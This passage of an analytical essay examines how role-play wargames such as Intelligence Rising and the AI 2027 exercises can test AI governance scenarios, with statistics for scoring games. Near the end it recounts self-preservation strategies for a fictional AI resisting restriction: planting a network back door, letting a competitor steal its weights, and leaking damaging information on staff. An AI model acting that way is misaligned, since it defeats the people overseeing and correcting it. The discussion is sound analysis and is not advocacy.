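Green tells a similar story about a business. When New Zealand split up its state electricity company in 1999, executives at a competitor, Contact Energy, role-played the managers of the new firms. They disregarded the exercise because the behavior it produced was so different from how they thought a sensible market should work. One of Contact's managers later said that the role-play had "already foretold the future" and that ignoring it had hurt the company. This is one manager's recollection, but it illustrates how surprising results, the most valuable a role-play can produce, are also the easiest to dismiss as bad acting.

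### How do the patterns from Intelligence Rising compare with 2026?

Nobody can score Intelligence Rising the way Green scored his conflicts, because its facilitators reported recurring patterns rather than dated predictions. Readers can still compare the patterns with later events. A comparison is a fair test if those events could have contradicted the pattern and the real situation resembles the one in which the pattern appeared, but otherwise it is an analogy.

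The designers deliberately set a fast schedule for technological progress, and they report that it proved accurate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that experts and professional forecasters in a 2022 tournament had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. The schedule's accuracy, which the designers assessed themselves, reflects either their skill or luck. It isn't evidence of whether role-play can anticipate decisions, because no player chose the pace.

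The choice of companies is just as fair a test, and the game did badly on it because its designers included no team for the start-ups that were building some of the best systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues questioned in 2024 whether start-ups could keep competing without large partners, as OpenAI had in Microsoft and Anthropic had in Alphabet and Amazon. So the designers were partly right about where the money and computing power would come from. But these partners didn't own the start-ups, and players of the standard game had no way to explore how an independent OpenAI would bargain with a president.

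No team delayed deploying RTAI over imminent safety concerns, but this finding is harder to compare with real decisions. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

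These decisions refute the broad claim that companies in a race will never hold back a product for safety, but not the narrower finding, because none of these systems is RTAI. OpenAI was also in a position to wait, because it had begun releasing the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, only weeks before and could release a safer successor later. A team in the last turn of Intelligence Rising has no later turn in which to deploy, and may expect a rival to deploy first. Anthropic paused training, and players in some of the games also paused development before they reached AGI. If anything, the events of 2026 resemble those early pauses.

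A change in Anthropic's policy more closely resembles the players' reasoning in the endgame. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This roughly matches the simple model of deployment, in which waiting makes sense only if the risk of being overtaken is small. But this is only a written policy, and Anthropic still paused some of its training six months later.

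The games also tended to split into an American and a Chinese bloc, each made up of a government and its companies. One of two relevant agreements from September 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press describes it as voluntary, with provisions for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026).

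American companies sided with their own government here, as they usually did in the games. This is weak evidence that the games anticipate real decisions, since almost anyone could have predicted it in 2020. The accord's terms are more interesting, because companies in the games often bargained for favourable regulation, and a voluntary accord with no legal force is about as favourable as regulation can be. But the match may be a coincidence, and nothing in the terms shows that the companies bargained for them. If the signatories keep their promises, the accord would be a small example of companies restraining themselves without any state requiring it, a possibility that a single axis from weak to strong governance leaves out.

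The other agreement is between countries in different blocs. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the two governments will hold regular talks and set up a channel for AI incidents. They use different names for the talks. The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026) that China's statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

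This is consistent with the bloc pattern, because rival blocs in the games also negotiated, often late and in a hurry. But it doesn't confirm the pattern, which allows for racing, talking, signing and cheating, and so fits nearly anything the two governments do. The more specific claim drawn from the games, that some party usually breaks an agreement to slow down or share RTAI, can't yet be tested, because a channel for reporting incidents doesn't limit anyone's research.

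Green's experiments also collected predictions from people who hadn't played, but none of these comparisons did. Without such predictions, we can't tell whether the games added anything to ordinary judgement. The next exchange between the American and Chinese governments, due by November 2026, would make a reasonable test. Several groups could act it out beforehand and choose from a list of possible outcomes, while the same number of people guessed the outcome after only reading the briefing.

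## How can simulations and axes be used together?

That test would combine the two methods, because an analyst would write the list of possible outcomes and the players would choose from it. Analysts can also combine the methods on a larger scale by using an axis to set a game's starting conditions, using material from a series of games to write a scenario, or running games to check whether a finished set of scenarios leaves out something that players do.

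### Starting the same game in different worlds

In *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis* (2020), game designer Ellie Bartels sorted policy games into four types by what they are meant to teach.

| Type | Purpose | A game that comes close |
|---|---|---|
| System exploration | Pooling what different people know about a problem, to see how its parts interact | RAND's Day After games, where advisers worked out who could shut down infected machines |
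| Alternative conditions | Comparing what players decide when one condition changes | The Taiwan game with 48 teams, where researchers varied a weapon's accuracy |
| Innovation | Finding new options | The free-form Intelligence Rising, which encouraged some unlikely actions |
| Evaluation | Judging how a proposed plan would hold up | The Cold War test of NATO's crisis stages |

A game that suits one purpose can be bad for another. One group's bizarre behaviour is useful in an innovation game, but in an alternative-conditions game it makes the effect of the changed condition harder to see. Bartels had given sponsors similar advice in War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, writing that broad questions tend to produce topics for further analysis and focused ones produce more specific hypotheses.

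Scenario axes fit most naturally into alternative-conditions games. A designer could use GO-Science's scale for global cooperation to start half the groups at 1, with rival blocs and broken supply chains, and the other half at 5, with shared standards. The teams, the technology and the facilitator's instructions would be the same for every group. After the first turn, the players' moves would determine each group's cooperation score.

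If groups that start with a cooperation score of 1 stay near 1 and groups that start at 5 stay near 5, scenario writers lose little by holding the score constant. If both drift to 2 within a few turns, writers who give a scenario a 5 need to explain what keeps cooperation so high. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", which have similar domestic control but opposite cooperation scores, would make good starting points if the designer made their other conditions equal.

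The comparison needs many games. Suppose a treaty would survive in 70% of games that start with high cooperation and 30% of those that start with low cooperation. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a designer needs about 24 games of each kind, or 48 in total. That is more than the 43 games of Intelligence Rising that its facilitators analysed. If the true rates were 60% and 40%, the designer would need about 97 of each. Language models could play that many games cheaply, but their choices would have to resemble people's more closely for the results to be useful. With one game per condition, as in the versions with a worried Washington and a worried Beijing that *Reflections from an AI Futures TTX* describes, a designer can form a hypothesis but can't test it.

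Companies combine scenarios and games for a similar reason. *Combining scenario planning and business wargaming to better anticipate future competitive dynamics* (Schwarz, Ram and Rohrbeck, 2019) uses scenarios to cover changes in the business environment and a wargame to cover how competitors respond to one another. Schwarz's page *Business Wargaming* also describes wargaming as a practical alternative to traditional scenario planning when managers want to evaluate a strategy before they carry it out.

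Fixed axes and role-play are easier to combine for a company than for AI governance. An energy firm can write a scenario with a high carbon price and ask its managers to play rival firms in it. The price can stay fixed because none of those firms sets it. In an AI governance game, the players are the governments whose cooperation the axis measures. If the designer fixes cooperation for the whole game, the players have nothing left to decide about treaties.

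An axis should stay fixed during play only if it describes something no player controls. The difficulty of detecting a secret training run is a good candidate. Playing a game can't reveal how hard detection is, just as it can't credibly predict how a new weapon will perform, an example from a game designer in War on the Rocks. Engineers would have to estimate the difficulty, and the treaty game's designer could then run it with detection set to easy and to hard.

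### What did the exercises contribute to *AI 2027*?

The AI Futures Project did the reverse, using games as material for a written scenario. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They first wrote the ending in which the race continues, because it seemed the most plausible to them. They then went back to the branching point and worked out what would most likely leave humans in control.

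The published counts of the exercises differ. *AI 2027* puts the number that informed it at approximately 25. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page puts it at more than a dozen, "with hundreds of different people", and says the project has developed and run over 30 in all. These figures are compatible, since 25 is more than a dozen and some exercises may not have informed the scenario. The attendance also suggests a number well above 12, because at eight to 14 people per exercise, 12 exercises have at most 168 places, while 25 have 200 to 350.

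Play starts at the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human, and China has stolen the model and is running its own copy. The AI Futures Project chose this moment because it is the last one in the story that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They think major government intervention is unlikely before then, but that governments will consider extreme moves afterwards. The scenario relies heavily on extrapolating trends in computing power and benchmark scores for the earlier period. The games concentrate on the later period, when events depend much more on the choices of a few leaders.

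Kokotajlo and his co-authors emphasise that researching the scenario and running the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are when they discuss the subject. They say the work also gave them a better sense of the strategic landscape. In a discussion, someone can say that the US government would "step in", but a person playing the president has to say which company's data centres she is taking, under which law, and who will run them. The scenario has this level of detail. In August 2027, for example, the White House draws up a plan to seize the data centres of trailing companies under the Defense Production Act and give them to the leading one, raising its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

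AI 2027 drew on role-play exercises, but its account of how it was written doesn't attribute any particular plot event to them, so their effect on the story's governance is hard to judge. The games varied a great deal. Most ended with superintelligence, all had cyberattacks, some had an invasion of Taiwan, and a few had a third world war. A written scenario with two endings can't represent this range or show how often each event occurred. In the story, a joint committee of company and government representatives oversees the leading developer from October 2027, but readers can't tell whether that arrangement was common in the games or never occurred. It would help readers a lot to see, beside each major event, the number of games in which it happened.

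The scenario and the games also aren't independent. The exercise starts from a point in the scenario where a theft has already happened, so it isn't surprising that every game includes cyberattacks. If the games then develop as the scenario does, that is some evidence that the scenario is coherent, but little evidence that its starting point is right.

### Testing the combinations that scenario writers discarded

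When scenario writers discard a combination as implausible, they make a claim that players can test. The Centre for Future Generations' claims are unusually easy to test because it published thresholds for its nine parameters and a list of combinations it removed.

One item on the list combines a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China, and no multilateral agreement. A front-runner here is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. The think tank assumed that these three conditions couldn't coexist, which removes 64 of the 512 combinations.

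However, the think tank defines the narrow lead in two incompatible ways. In its table of parameters, the best American developer must be less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, but in the explanation of the discarded combination, the lead must be at least a year. Under the table's definition, the combination is impossible with an American front-runner, which is at least a year ahead of every Chinese developer. The definition doesn't rule out the combination with a Chinese front-runner, because the best American developer is then behind, which counts as less than a year ahead.

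The 2021 game of Intelligence Rising ended roughly this way, with China far ahead and no treaty in force, so the players may have reached a combination that the think tank discarded. That depends on whether being behind counts as a "narrow lead", which somebody needs to decide before the game.

The think tank also discarded the scenario of an arms race without AI that can greatly accelerate AI research. To test this decision, a designer could start a game well before that acceleration and see whether the US and China teams launch large national projects anyway. The think tank's threshold is over $10 billion of investment, nationalisation, or a far-reaching public-private partnership, on both sides. If several groups cross it, the decision to discard the scenario looks doubtful.

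A test like this works only if the game can reach the combination in question. The think tank's multilateral agreement needs at least 20 countries or regions, including the EU. If the United States and China are the only governments in the game, the players can't sign one unless the facilitator speaks for the other 18, so their failure to sign one results from which governments the game includes.

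Games can also test the choice of parameters. The think tank considered a parameter for whether a leading company had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy without the required protections, which should force it to pause. It left this out because it thought it would mainly affect other things, such as which developers lead and how likely a treaty is. If companies in several games behave very differently under the same treaty, company restraint should be a separate parameter.

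### How to score a game

To compare games with a scenario set, someone has to turn a few hours of argument into values. The facilitator is a poor choice for this, because she has already ruled on many of the events and may remember the story better than the details. A better procedure starts with definitions, which the designer writes before anyone plays:

| Variable | Score at the end of each turn | A borderline case to settle in advance |
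|---|---|---|
| Domestic control | Yes if a law or order binds the country's AI developers and the government can enforce it | The law has passed, but no agency has started work |
| Agreement signed | Yes if at least two governments have accepted limits on AI | They have only promised to keep talking |
| Agreement kept | Yes if every party complied throughout the turn, including in secret | A government privately let its company break the rules |
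| Company restraint | Yes if a company gave up a useful step that no law or treaty prohibited | The company wanted to take the step but had no researchers left |

The designer then records everything, including secret moves and private conversations. Someone scoring the 2021 game from its public updates alone would have missed that the US had permitted Alphabet's breach.

After the game, at least two coders who took no part in it score every turn separately. They shouldn't know which result the designer hopes for, and they shouldn't discuss the scores until all of them have finished. Scoring by turn distinguishes a treaty that lasts eight years and then collapses from one that nobody ever obeyed.

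Raw agreement between coders can be misleading if most answers are "no". Suppose two coders make 200 judgements each, agree on 85% of them, and each answer "yes" 20% of the time. If they had answered at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 0.2² + 0.8², or 68%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement:

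(0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53.

That level of agreement is mediocre. The coders should look at where they disagreed, rewrite the definitions and score a new set of games, because testing the revised definitions on the old games would make them look better than they are.

The coders also need a space for anything important that the variables don't cover, such as a company moving its data centres to a country with no AI law. They should note why the players made their choices, because two treaties can collapse for different reasons. The Hoover Institution considers wargames valuable mainly for what they reveal about the choices that lead to an outcome.

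The last step is to tabulate how many games reached each combination and how many ended there. If the coders distinguish signing an agreement from keeping it, there are three possibilities: no agreement, one that somebody breaks, and one that everyone keeps. With yes-or-no scores for domestic control and company restraint, this gives 12 combinations (2 × 3 × 2) instead of the eight in the original table. Scoring two countries and two companies separately raises the number to 48.

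The number of games limits how many variables are useful. If all 48 combinations were equally likely as endings, we would expect about 19 to be empty after 43 games by chance alone. With 12 equally likely combinations, all would probably have appeared. A designer with a few dozen games should therefore choose a handful of variables and keep the finer details in the notes.

### What if a combination never appears?

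A single game is enough to show that players can reach a combination. Showing that they rarely do so takes many more.

Suppose a combination has probability p in each game. The chance of not seeing it in n independent games is (1 − p)ⁿ. If we set this to 5% and solve for p, we get the highest probability that is still compatible with never seeing the combination, at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

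| Games without the combination | It could still occur in up to |
|---|---|
| 4, as in RAND's Robot Insurgency report | 53% of games |
| 17, the Intelligence Rising games with completed forms | 16% |
| 43, all the Intelligence Rising games in the study | 6.7% |
| 59 | 5% |

Four runs of a game therefore can't rule out an outcome that would happen more than half the time. A designer needs 59 games to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, an outcome that has a 5% chance of happening in each game. To have the same chance of seeing three such outcomes at least once each, she needs about 80.

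The row for 43 games is too optimistic for Intelligence Rising, because a combination missing from the study may have occurred in one of the 26 games without a form, and the facilitators may have forgotten it.

The formula also assumes that the games are independent, but three people ran all 43. If one facilitator thinks that secret training is almost impossible to hide, treaties will probably fare similarly in all of her games. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this kind of clustering. If each facilitator runs m games and the correlation between results under the same facilitator is r, then n games are worth about

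n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With three facilitators running about 14 games each and an invented correlation of 0.2, the 43 games are worth about 12. The limit then rises from 6.7% to about 22%. In the extreme case, where the facilitator completely determines whether a combination can occur, 43 games are worth only three, and the limit is 63%. Players drawn from the same professional circles make the sample weaker in the same way.

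Rule changes cause a separate problem because they affect whether a combination is possible at all. Suppose a treaty has a realistic chance of surviving only when the facilitator doesn't use the optional defection check. If she used the check in 23 of the 43 games, only the other 20 provide useful evidence about survival, and the limit is 14%. Adding more games with the check wouldn't lower it. A researcher who pools games from different years should first work out which versions allowed each combination.

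Even with independent games and stable rules, a move may be missing because nobody thought of it. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a committee decides to restrict Agent-4, a very capable AI that has been working against its developer. A reader argued online that Agent-4 could have protected itself beforehand, fairly safely, by hiding a back door in the company's network, letting a competitor steal a copy of it, or influencing politics by leaking damaging information about employees who wanted to slow down. One of the scenario's authors called this the best objection so far. He replied that none of it had happened in the project's wargames, but allowed that the players might have lacked imagination.

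If there were about 25 games, then by the formula each of these strategies could occur in up to 11% of games. But it matters more how likely players would have been to find a strategy if it was a good one. Suppose we start out 50% confident that letting a competitor steal the model would work for Agent-4, and assume that players never try it if it wouldn't.

| Chance of players trying it in each game, if it would work | Chance of never seeing it in 25 games, if it would work | Our confidence afterwards |
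|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 60% | 38% |

The strategy's absence from 25 games almost refutes it if it is obvious to good players, but barely changes our minds if it is hard to think of. It seems hard to think of here, since a person with half an hour per turn is playing the role of Agent-4, which is supposed to be better than any human at AI research. In the discussion, a reader thought of moves that hundreds of players apparently hadn't made, which is a small example of the reverse of Schelling's argument.

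The project could learn more by adding the move to its next games than by waiting for somebody to try it. Half the groups could start from the usual situation, and half after Agent-4 has let a competitor steal a copy of it. If the committee's restrictions worked equally often in both halves, the objection would be much weaker, at least for games with human players. If the restrictions usually failed when a competitor had a copy, the slowdown ending would need another explanation for why Agent-4 never let one be stolen.
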